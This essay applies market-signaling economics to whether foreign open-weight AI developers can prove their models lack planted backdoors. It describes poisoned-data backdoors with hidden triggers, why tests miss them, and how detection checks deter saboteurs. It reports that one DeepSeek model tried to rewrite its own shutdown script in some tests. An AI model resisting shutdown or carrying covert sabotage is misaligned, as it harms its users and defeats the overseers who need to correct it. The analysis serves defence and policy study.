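# Credible signals a foreign AI developer could send to overcome distrust based on its country of origin

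## Why buyers cannot tell an honest foreign model from a sabotaged one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, usually without the data used to train it. Chinese companies make many of the most capable ones. American businesses use these Chinese models heavily, but American officials distrust China. Part of that distrust concerns hidden sabotage, which is harmful behavior that a developer deliberately builds into a model and tries to hide from testing.

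A developer that has done nothing of the kind would like to prove it. Its word alone is what economists call cheap talk, because a dishonest developer could say the same thing at the same cost. A costly signal would carry more weight: an action that a dishonest developer would find too expensive or too risky to copy. Candidates include publishing the training data, proving how the training went, admitting outside auditors, training on computers abroad and accepting penalties in advance. How much any of these is worth depends on what a buyer can already learn from the model itself. ("Buyer" here means anyone who adopts a model, including the many who pay the developer nothing.)

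### How developers train and release a model

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The numbers start out random. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model predicts the next word over trillions of words of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the numbers slightly so that the model would predict the same text better. In post-training, the developer uses sample answers and rewards for completed tasks to turn the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out work with software tools. Most of the resulting behavior comes from the data and rewards rather than from written rules, and each piece of it is spread across many numbers.

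A developer releases a model openly by posting its weights, the numbers that training produces, on a public site. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and posted the weights eleven days later, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Anyone could then download all 2.8 trillion weights for free, modify them and run them on owned or rented machines. Developers usually keep the training text, the code that filtered it and the records of the training run private, so buyers get the finished model with very little evidence of how it was made.

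### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden sabotage that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. A developer can plant one through ordinary training by adding poisoned data, meaning training examples in which requests containing the trigger get a harmful answer while other requests get a normal one. For example, a developer could train a coding assistant to write sound code in general, but to include a subtle security hole whenever the project files mention a certain government agency.

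Outsiders can also try to sabotage a model. Staheli (2026), in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, described an attacker who plants blog posts and forum threads where a developer is likely to collect training text, written to blend in with the surrounding content. An honest developer could therefore release a harmful model without knowing it.

The trigger also lets a saboteur target foreigners. Everyone downloads the same file, including users in the developer's own country, so sabotage aimed at foreigners has to depend on some condition. Those domestic users can include the military. A July 2026 tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility required integrating models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

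Ordinary use does not reveal a dormant backdoor because the trigger never appears. Benchmark questions do not contain the trigger either, and a well-made backdoor leaves the answers to trigger-free questions as good as before, so the model's average score barely changes. Blind guessing is also impractical. A trigger of four consecutive words from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about six billion billion possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second would need roughly 200,000 years to try them all.

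In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned in a joint report that the behavior and security properties of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." Their evidence includes work by independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This pattern resembles a backdoor because the quality of the code depends on something irrelevant to the programming task, but it does not establish intent. Training a model to avoid certain subjects could plausibly damage its other answers near those subjects by accident. Politically sensitive topics are also an obvious thing to test. Buyers cannot count on a trigger being so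 obvious, because a saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would choose one that nobody would think of.

### What downloadable weights do give a buyer

A suspicious buyer is still much better off with open weights than with a model that the developer runs on its own servers. Users can run an open-weight model on their own computers, study how it works and modify it, according to a definition that appears alongside Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

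Running a foreign model locally keeps the user's data away from the developer. Airbnb told House investigators that it runs customized versions of Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba on servers in the United States. The committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, IANS reported.

The developer also cannot change a model file once a user has downloaded it, whereas a developer that serves a model over the internet can replace it at any time or give different customers different versions. The user can compute a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and check later that nothing has changed, so a test result from March still describes the same weights in December. Any sabotage in the file was there on the day of release, and it remains there as evidence for anyone who works out how to find it.

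A buyer who has the weights can inspect the model by reading every parameter, running any number of tests without the developer watching, and recording what happens inside the model as it works. But the buyer cannot tell from trillions of unlabeled numbers how the model will respond to every possible input. Access to the weights therefore helps an auditor but does not by itself settle whether the model has been sabotaged.

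### Akerlof's market for lemons

The economic analysis of this situation goes back to George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example is the used car, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

Suppose the quality of used cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x, and a potential buyer values it at 1.5x. Every car is worth more to the buyer than to its owner, so if both sides could see quality and buyers had enough money, every car would be sold.

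If buyers cannot judge a car's quality, all cars must sell at a single price, p. An owner will sell only a car worth no more than p to him, so the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to p and average p/2. Buyers value that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. At a price of 1, the cars on offer average 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to buyers. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw, the average falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars sell. If buyers could have afforded all the cars, they and the owners together lose an average of half a unit of value per car.

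The collapse is not inevitable. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, gives a simpler version with two qualities. If a share λ of the goods is bad, and buyers value bad and good units at w_L and w_H, they will pay at most the average, w̄ = λw_L + (1 − λ)w_H, for a unit of unknown quality. Sellers of good units leave only if they value their own goods above w̄. A market can therefore survive a few mildly defective cars, but it is at much greater risk when the bad units are very bad, because then even a small λ lowers the average a lot.

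Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that cheats drive out. He listed institutions that help: guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names let buyers punish the maker of a bad product by not buying again, and licenses certify skill.

### A good whose quality stays unknown

Most of those remedies rely on the buyer eventually discovering the product's quality. The owner of a lemon finds out within months, and can then claim on the guarantee or avoid the brand. Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, and wine as an example of experience goods, which they can judge after use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, by Darby and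 Karni (1973), added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after use.

In the standard example, a driver whose car runs again after a repair does not know whether it needed a new part, or even whether the mechanic fitted one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the folk remedy of asking the mechanic to leave the old part in the trunk.

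A possibly sabotaged model raises the second half of that worry, because the buyer knows he needs a model without sabotage but cannot tell whether he got one. A year of good service is little evidence that the model is clean, since a model with a dormant backdoor would have served him just as well. Even when the sabotage takes effect, he may not recognize it. A security hole in a program looks much the same whether a model put it there deliberately or by mistake, and honest models make many mistakes. Brand names and repeat business therefore do much less to deter sabotage, because customers cannot punish a developer for sabotage they never notice.

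Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that markets for credence goods can keep sellers honest under certain conditions, one of which is that the buyer can verify what the seller did or the seller is liable for a bad result. All the economic models of such markets that they reviewed include one of these two assumptions. A free download normally meets neither, because the user cannot see how the model was trained and often has no contract under which to claim. For example, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both told the House committees that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. Creane and Jeitschko, who study how markets for experience and credence goods get started, begin from Akerlof's warning that hidden quality can drive out better products.

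### How small the chance of sabotage has to be

Suppose a model is worth 10 units of money more to a user than the next best option. Sabotage would cost the user 1,000 units in ordinary use, such as summarizing customer complaints, and 100,000 in critical use, such as helping to run a power grid. If q is the chance that the model carries sabotage that will harm this user, the average gain from adopting it is 10 − 1,000q in ordinary use and 10 − 100,000q in critical use. The user should adopt the model only if the average gain is above zero.

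| Use | Value of the model | Loss from sabotage | Adopt only if the chance is below | Average result if the chance is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | +5 |
| Critical | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% | −490 |

A user who puts the chance of sabotage at 0.5% should use the model for ordinary work but not for critical work. These choices are consistent because the user's opinion of the developer is the same in both cases and only the stakes differ.

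The thresholds depend on how good the alternatives are. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees found that the best American open-weight model was tenth in the latest independent ranking they had consulted, behind six Chinese models. If a nearly as good American model reduced the foreign model's advantage from 10 to 1, both thresholds would fall tenfold, and a user with the same 0.5% estimate should stop using the foreign model even for ordinary work.

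The chance of sabotage a user can tolerate also depends on the size of the loss, which the server's operator can limit. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, not on who made the model, Semafor reported. She is largely right about data theft, and the House committees concede much of this, but a backdoor is in the weights and works the same on a server in Virginia as on one in Hangzhou. The operator can still cut the model off from the internet and from sensitive systems. If that reduces the loss from sabotage from 1,000 to 200, the user can tolerate a 5% chance of it. This works for a model that sorts support tickets, but much less well for one that writes software, because the code is meant to run outside the isolated server.

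### Wide adoption and narrow trust

Distrust has not emptied this market, though Akerlof's model alone might suggest it would. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the leading public repository of open models, reported in March that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over the past year and had overtaken American ones. Other developers had built more than 113,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same small models, which the company says inflates their counts. The House committees also cite a 41% share, but this is apparently the same statistic, not separate confirmation.

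The committees' company records are better evidence of real use. Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another Qwen-based model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS reported that DoorDash could drop most of them almost immediately but might need six months to replace one built into a larger system.

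In Akerlof's mechanism, buyers' suspicion lowers the price until honest sellers withdraw. Here the price is already zero, so suspicion cannot lower it, and an honest developer has little reason to withdraw, since one more download costs it almost nothing. It may hope to earn money elsewhere, for example from large customers. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, and that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If developers begin to charge more widely, distrust may lower the prices they can get.

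The older logic still holds in critical uses. At a 0.5% chance of sabotage, the model is worth minus 490 to a power grid operator, so the developer would have to pay the operator to take it. This is true even if the developer is honest and the model would have been worth 10. Honest developers therefore lose customers in sensitive uses along with dishonest ones. The committees' recommendations would likewise bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, while leaving most private use alone. According to Just Security, 179 AI companies supported an open letter against restricting Chinese open-weight models, and Google, Amazon and OpenAI later joined them.

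Wide adoption does not show that users have weighed the risk and found it below 1%. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, says that companies chasing lower costs will ignore security, as they always have. Some users had no chance to weigh the risk. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified it.

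Sabotage is only one reason for official distrust. The committees also object that Chinese developers copied capabilities from American models, and that American firms may come to depend on suppliers who answer to the Chinese government. Even a perfect proof that a model contains no backdoor would not address either objection.

Buyers cannot judge the model itself, so they judge it by its country, which is the more stubborn problem for an honest developer. Akerlof observed that when buyers judge quality by a group's average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group rather than to the seller who supplied it. A Chinese company that spent heavily on keeping its training clean would slightly raise the standing of all Chinese models but bear the whole cost itself. Just Security proposes requiring safety tests of every capable model, wherever it comes from, instead of judging by country.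 But those tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control, and a model with a backdoor could pass all of them.

Akerlof used hiring to illustrate one way out of this problem. Employers who know nothing else about an applicant may judge by race. Schools can replace that crude guess by grading each student, he wrote, but only if employers find the school credible. A developer in a distrusted country needs similarly credible evidence about its own model. For critical uses, a buyer who initially puts the chance of sabotage at 0.5% would need evidence strong enough to cut that estimate more than fiftyfold.

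## When a signal separates honest developers from dishonest ones

### Spence's job market

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how a degree could be evidence of an applicant's ability even if the applicant had learned nothing useful. Suppose less able workers produce 1 unit of value and abler workers produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. An amount of schooling y costs less able workers y, counting effort as well as money, but costs abler workers only y/2 because they find it easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

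Meeting the standard y* raises any worker's wage by 1. It costs a less able worker y*, so he doesn't study if y* is above 1. It costs an abler worker y*/2, so he studies if y* is below 2. Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and employers who rely on it will find that they judged every applicant correctly. If the standard were 0.5, everyone would meet it, and if it were 3, nobody would. Economists call both outcomes pooling, because the two groups behave alike and employers learn nothing.

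The signal works only because it costs the worse type more. If schooling cost everyone y, everyone would study when the standard was below 1 and nobody would when it was above 1, so no standard could separate the two types. An honest developer therefore can't prove its honesty merely by spending a lot of money in public.

Even a signal that works can leave those who send it worse off. In Spence's example, an abler worker spends at least half a unit on schooling and ends up with at most 1.5. If three quarters of workers were able and employers paid everyone the average, he would get 1.75 without any schooling. Honest developers would likewise do better if buyers trusted everyone, and they have little reason to send a signal where buyers already adopt their models freely. They have more reason to send one for uses such as power grids, where a cautious buyer would otherwise reject every model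 from a distrusted country.

### The condition for a model developer

Schooling is harder for some people than for others, but a saboteur can upload a data set or admit an inspector about as easily as an honest developer can. The difference in cost that separates them therefore has to come mainly from the risk of getting caught. In 1976, Spence drew a similar distinction between signals whose cost varies with the seller's quality and contracts whose terms depend on what the buyer later observes about the product, as *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) recounts. Buyers may never observe sabotage through ordinary use, so a signal about it needs a check that could reveal it.

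Consider a developer that is deciding whether to send a signal that includes such a check. Five quantities matter:

- B is the developer's gain if buyers trust it.
- S is the extra value of successful sabotage to a dishonest developer.
- c is the cost of the signal.
- p is the detection probability, meaning the chance that the check exposes sabotage if sabotage is present.
- L is the penalty if the check exposes it.

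A developer that sends no signal gets zero. An honest developer that sends it gains B and pays c, so it signals if

B > c.

A dishonest developer pays c as well. With probability 1 − p it escapes detection and gets both the trust and the sabotage, B + S. With probability p it gets neither and pays L. It therefore refrains from signaling if

(1 − p)(B + S) − pL < c.

The signal separates the two kinds of developer when both conditions hold. Solving the second one for p gives the detection probability that separation requires:

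p > (B + S − c) / (B + S + L).

Suppose B is 100, S is 200, c is 40 and L is 50, all in millions of dollars. An honest developer sends the signal and keeps 100 − 40 = 60. A dishonest developer is deterred from sending it only if p is above 260/350, or about 74%. If p were 70%, it could expect 0.3 × 300 − 0.7 × 50 = 55 from sending the signal, which is more than the 40 the signal costs. If p were 80%, it could expect only 20, so it would not send the signal.

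A more expensive signal can make up for a weaker check, but only to a limited extent:

| Cost of the signal | Detection probability needed | What an honest developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 100 |
| 40 | 74% | 60 |
| 90 | 60% | 10 |

If the signal costs 100, the honest developer gains nothing by sending it, and deterring the saboteur still requires a detection probability of 57%. A larger penalty also lowers the required probability, if the buyer can collect it.

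These figures hold only if the check never accuses an honest developer. If it falsely accuses one with probability f, the honest developer's gain falls to (1 − f)B − fL − c. In this example, the honest developer would stop signaling once f passed 40%. False accusations would start to ruin honest companies well before that, so a buyer cannot raise p simply by treating every oddity as sabotage.

If p is zero, no expense can separate honest developers from saboteurs. The honest developer signals only when c is below B, but the saboteur signals whenever c is below B + S. The saboteur will therefore pay any price the honest developer would, because trust is worth more to someone who plans to abuse it. In Spence's model, able workers had the advantage in sending the signal, but here the saboteur has it. Only a saboteur would pay a price between 100 and 300, so a buyer who sees a company spend 150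 to win trust that could earn an honest business only 100 should become more suspicious.

If a saboteur works for a government, the government may pay for the signal. If it repaid 30 of the signal's cost of 40, the required detection probability would rise from 74% to 83%. If the developer paid in full but the sabotage was worth 2,000 to it instead of 200, the requirement would be 96%. Buyers don't know how much the sabotage is worth (S) or who is paying, so they cannot calculate the threshold with much confidence. A better check helps against every kind of saboteur, including those a more expensive signal wouldn't deter because someone else pays for it.

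### Pledges and DeepSeek's risk policy

A promise that nobody can check is cheap talk, with both c and p close to zero. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments that closely resembled the pledges international AI companies had made around a summit in Seoul earlier that year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The signatories promised to test their models for severe dangers and to be open about the capabilities and limits of their most advanced models. Such promises may make models safer, but they are almost worthless as evidence against sabotage, because a company that had planted a backdoor would also have had good reason to sign, since refusing would have attracted attention.

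DeepSeek made more detailed promises on December 3, 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. 程 (2026) explains in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that, for each danger, DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the most advanced models of any kind. It can release the weights of a model that falls short of the best open ones. If a model matches or passes them, DeepSeek must carry out a further risk analysis, apply safeguards, test the model without server-side filters and get approval from an ethics committee. It will not release the weights of a model at the frontier unless the analysis finds a safety margin.

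Outsiders will be able to check some of these promises but not others, and few of them bear on sabotage:

| DeepSeek's promise | Can outsiders check it later? | Does it bear on hidden sabotage? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a model card, a short document about the model, with every release | Yes, on the day of release | Only through what the card contains |
| Describe the training data in the card | They can see that a description exists, but not whether it is true | Yes, if it is detailed enough to test |
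| Test models without server-side filters | Yes, by running similar tests on the released weights | Very little, since the tests would not contain a secret trigger |
| Review data sources and filter the training text | No | Yes, against poisoned data from outsiders |
| Require committee approval for stronger models | No | Very little |
| Require a safety margin for frontier models | No, because DeepSeek records it internally | No |

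The policy covers four dangers, which involve what users might do with a model or what a model might do by itself. They do not include harm that DeepSeek deliberately builds in, so the company could follow the policy fully and still release a model with a backdoor.

Even the promises that outsiders could check leave DeepSeek considerable discretion. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will rely on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. Without fixed limits, critics will find it hard to show that DeepSeek exceeded them. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the ethics committee will have at least seven members from departments such as management, law and product development, and will invite outside experts when necessary. 刘 also cautions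 that companies may not keep their own safety pledges when safety conflicts with profit.

The policy is still worth more than a general pledge, because it makes some future failures visible. It requires each model card to state that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, summarize the results, and give the reasons for releasing the model. If the next card lacks that statement, anyone can see that DeepSeek broke its promise.

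DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), with the fee agreed in advance and no veto over the findings. Some findings were unflattering. For example, ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. An outside test is riskier than a pledge for a company with something to hide. But this test was for systemic risks, so a company whose only secret was a well-made backdoor would have had little reason to worry about it.

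DeepSeek argues that releasing weights is itself a form of transparency because outsiders can examine how the model behaves. In the separation condition, a saboteur faces a higher p with an open release than with a model that stays on the developer's servers, since anyone can keep the file and search it for years. That added risk is real, but every open-weight developer takes it on, so it does not distinguish one from another.

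### Why silence proves little

Buyers might learn something from a developer's refusal to offer evidence. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why buyers should infer low quality from a seller's silence. Their sellers can prove their quality or say nothing, but they cannot lie. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and proof is free. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would value each product at the average, 50, so every seller above 50 would gain by disclosing. The remaining silent sellers would average 25, so those above 25 would then disclose, and so on until only the worst had nothing to gain by disclosing.

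The argument weakens quickly if disclosure is costly. Suppose proof costs every seller 20. Sellers whose products are worth less than 40 now stay silent, and buyers value those products at 20, the group's average. A seller at exactly 40 gets 20 either way, because disclosing earns 40 and costs 20. Two fifths of sellers are silent, and many of them are far from the worst. If proof costs 50 or more, nobody discloses and buyers learn nothing from silence.

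Honest AI developers also have reasons to stay silent. Detailed disclosures can help competitors, and politics can discourage them further. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks without revealing what the evaluation covered or when it took place. Experts told the paper that Chinese companies keep such information to themselves because Beijing is wary about AI threats. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish risk reports, partly because doing so helps them raise money. A buyer who took silence as a sign of guilt would therefore be reacting partly to the difference between two political systems.

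Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that proof exists and that buyers know the seller has it. No developer can currently prove that a model contains no backdoor. An honest but careless company may not have kept the training records that would help its case.

### How states reassure each other

Governments have long faced a similar problem, since a peaceful state and an aggressive one will both claim to be peaceful. Political scientists call the attempt to prove good intentions "reassurance". Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassurance is generally harder than proving that a threat is serious.

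Yoder's basic rule, that a credible signal must hurt a dishonest sender but need not hurt an honest one, matches the separation condition. For example, a leader who publicly threatens war will look weak if she backs down, so the threat hurts her only if she was bluffing. Signals that hurt only dishonest senders seem scarce when states try to reassure each other. A state that cuts its army to calm one neighbor becomes more vulnerable to all the others, whatever its intentions. Honest states therefore hesitate to send strong signals, and dishonest states can pass as honest by copying weak ones.

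An honest AI developer is in a similar position. If it publishes its training methods to reassure American buyers, it also gives those methods to every competitor, including those in its own country. Honest developers lose as much from this as dishonest ones, because the loss doesn't depend on whether a developer has sabotaged its model.

Yoder also finds that growing power makes good behavior less informative. A rising state with hostile aims has reason to cooperate while it is weak and pursue those aims once it is stronger. This is one reason American observers struggled to interpret China's cooperation in the early 2000s, when even a hostile China would have wanted to avoid provoking the United States. For the same reason, a clean early model is weak evidence about later ones. A patient saboteur would build a good record while its models did low-stakes tasks such as summarizing support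 tickets, and act once they ran something important.

It can also be hard to tell which of a state's goals an action reflects. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarreled with Britain over disputes in the Western Hemisphere, but those quarrels revealed little about whether the two countries agreed on larger questions, which they mostly did. DeepSeek's policy presents the reverse problem. A company that sincerely wants to keep terrorists from using its model to make weapons may still be willing to help its own government spy on foreigners, so its concern about terrorism is poor evidence of whether it would help with spying.

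Yoder discusses one remedy, in which the suspicious side takes limited precautions however the other side behaves, so that hostile states gain less by pretending to be friendly. A model buyer can do this by isolating every model, even those it trusts, from sensitive systems. If isolation cut the value of successful sabotage from 200 to 50, the detection probability needed in the earlier example would fall from 74% to 55%. Isolation makes the developer's signal more credible and limits the damage if the signal is false.

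### Four ways to pay for a signal

Quek sorts costly signals into four mechanisms, based on when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has applied them to AI, with examples for governments and companies.

Quek also tested how people react to each mechanism. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a scenario in which one country threatens war unless another leaves a disputed territory. Each participant read about one mechanism, with the cost of the threat set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

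| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's example for AI | Score at no cost | Score at low cost | Score at high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens | Building test facilities | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
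| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its word | More interpretable models | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the mechanisms, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a free one. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs made both low-cost and high-cost signals more credible. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and with them the difference between a free signal and a high-cost one could easily have been due to chance. If buyers react similarly, a developer gains little from a token gesture, such as publishing a small sample of its data.

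The experiment measured what people find convincing, which may differ from what should convince them. It also concerned threats of war, and everyone eventually learns whether a country goes to war, while a backdoor in a model may never be discovered. This changes the value of all four mechanisms. A sunk cost is the same for a saboteur as for an honest developer, so without a check it does not separate them, even if it looks impressive. A saboteur who breaks a promise faces the penalty only if someone discovers the breach. A deposit that is returned when a model passes inspection is also returned to a saboteur whose model passes.

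Installment costs may be a more credible signal than Quek's participants judged them to be. A developer that admits inspectors for five years gives them many chances to find anything it is hiding, and a dishonest one has to keep fooling them as their methods improve. But the developer can also stop admitting them. Quek notes that a sender may have to tie its hands, for example with a contract, to make a promise of future costs believable.

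CSET's example of a reducible cost is a more interpretable model, one whose inner workings people can understand more easily. This signal would also suit an honest developer, who can recover part of the expense because such a model is easier to debug. Saboteurs who built one would be helping others find their backdoor. Yoder says signals with this kind of side benefit are common in threats but rare in reassurance, so developers that find one have an advantage over most governments.

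### Developers under orders and developers deceived

The separation condition applies to a willing saboteur, a developer that knows what its model contains and weighs the gain from sabotage against the risk. Two other kinds of developer could deliver a sabotaged model, and the signals that deter a willing saboteur work less well on them.

One is a company that is honest today but whose government later orders it to sabotage its next model. Suppose it would lose R by refusing, which would leave it with B − R. If it obeys and the sabotage benefits only the government, its expected payoff is (1 − p)B − pL. It therefore obeys if R is greater than p(B + L). With the earlier figures and a detection probability of 74%, it obeys when R is above about 111, and even certain detection would raise that threshold only to 150. A government that can close the company or imprison its managers can easily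 impose a larger loss than that.

Even a truthful signal of present honesty cannot rule out such an order later. Yoder cites a related argument by the political scientist James Fearon that long-term commitments are hard to make credible because leaders and circumstances change. Buyers have one protection that states lack, because evidence about a file they have already downloaded remains valid even if the developer changes. However, a buyer who installs the next version needs new evidence.

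The other is an honest company with a sabotaged model. An employee may have planted the backdoor, or an outsider may have poisoned the training data. A company unaware of the sabotage would sign any pledge, accept any penalty and invite any inspector as readily as a company whose model is clean, so its confidence is not evidence against sabotage. DeepSeek's promises to review its data sources and secure its systems are more relevant to this danger than to deliberate sabotage by the company, although outsiders cannot see how well it keeps them.

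### How strong the evidence has to be

Real signals rarely separate honest developers from dishonest ones perfectly. Buyers can measure how well a signal does so with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an honest developer would produce the evidence divided by the probability that a dishonest one would. If 90% of honest developers would produce it and 30% of dishonest ones would, the ratio is 3. After seeing the evidence, the buyer multiplies the prior odds that the developer is honest by this ratio.

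A buyer who initially puts the chance of sabotage at 2% starts with odds of 49 to 1 in the developer's favor. The ordinary user, who should adopt a model only if the chance is below 1%, needs odds of 99 to 1, so a likelihood ratio of 99/49, or about 2, is enough. The critical user, whose limit is 0.01%, needs odds of 9,999 to 1 and therefore a ratio of about 204.

| Evidence | Share of honest developers that would produce it | Share of dishonest developers that would produce it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sabotage afterwards |
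|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pledge that every company signs | 100% | 100% | 1 | 2% |
| Passing a check with p = 50% | 100% | 50% | 2 | about 1% |
| Passing a check with p = 80%, if every saboteur tries | 100% | 20% | 5 | 0.4% |
| Passing the same check, if one saboteur in ten tries | 100% | 2% | 50 | 0.04% |
| Silence, when most honest developers are silent | 90% | 100% | 0.9 | 2.2% |
| Silence, when few honest developers are silent | 10% | 100% | 0.1 | 17% |

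Fairly modest evidence can satisfy an ordinary user. A check that catches only half of all sabotage is just about enough, even if it deters nobody.

Deterrence makes the same check much more informative. With p at 80%, saboteurs that value success at 200 stay away, while those that value it at 2,000 still try. If one saboteur in ten values success at 2,000, only 2% of saboteurs both try and pass, and the ratio rises from 5 to 50. To reach a ratio of 204 with this check, a critical user would have to believe that no more than about one saboteur in forty would try, but it has no good way of knowing this about a foreign government. If it assumes that every saboteur will try, it needs a check that catches at least 99.5% of sabotage.

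The ratio also falls when the signal is too expensive for most honest developers. If only a fifth of honest developers sent it, the ratio of 50 would drop to 10. The buyer's final estimate for a developer that sends the signal would then be about 0.2%.

The two rows on silence show that its meaning depends on how many other developers publish their training data. When nearly every developer keeps its data private, a silent one looks hardly worse than average. If publication became normal, silence would raise the estimate from 2% to 17%, and even ordinary users should avoid the model. The first honest developers to publish would therefore increase the pressure on the rest to do the same.

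Buyers can multiply the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence, so three pieces with a ratio of 6 each have a combined ratio of 216. But two audits that search for the same triggers are not independent, because if one misses a backdoor, the other probably will too.

Infiltration limits how much any signal of good faith can reassure users. Suppose the initial 2% consists of a 1.5% chance that the developer knowingly sabotaged the model and a 0.5% chance that someone else did so without its knowledge. A perfect signal of honesty would remove only the first risk, cutting the chance of sabotage about fourfold, to 0.5%. That is low enough for the ordinary user but still about fifty times too high for the critical one. The critical user needs evidence about the data, the training or the model itself, which could reveal sabotage that the developer does not know about.

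## Publishing the training data, code and data pipeline

An honest developer could offer its training data as evidence, because a complete and truthful record of that data would include any poisoned examples, whoever added them. In practice, developers publish anything from a short description of the data to nearly all of it.

### Four levels of disclosure

| Level | What the developer publishes | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
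|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | A description of the model's design, training methods and test scores | The design and the scores, using the weights | Nearly everything about the data |
| Pipeline | The code that collects, filters and mixes the training text | How the filters work and what they would let through | Which text went in, unless the sources are public |
| Full data with code | The training text itself and the training software | Every published document, by reading or searching | Whether the developer left anything out |
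| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | Roughly when a behavior first appeared | What happened between one copy and the next |

A technical report provides almost no credible evidence that a developer hasn't sabotaged its model. Anyone with the weights can count the model's layers and repeat its benchmark tests, but nobody outside the company can confirm a claim that it trained the model on carefully filtered web pages.

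A published pipeline gives outsiders more to examine. Marin, an open project with ten full-time staff and non-profit funding, publishes its pipeline in unusual detail. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts with 152 public datasets, which hold 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The software removes 2.3 billion duplicate documents and any documents that contain benchmark answers, then sorts the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality. To decide how heavily to sample each group, the team trained more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures and compared their scores. An outsider can look up where each dataset came from and test whether the filters would have stopped a particular harmful document.

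Intermediate checkpoints are most useful once somebody already suspects a problem. On November 30, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released five small models with their data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 saved most of the checkpoints every 1,000 training steps, according to its *Introducing Olmicro*. If a tester found that one of these models behaved strangely after a certain phrase, they could try the phrase on each checkpoint in turn, find the interval in which the behavior appeared, and search the training data from that interval.

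### What open projects and Chinese companies publish

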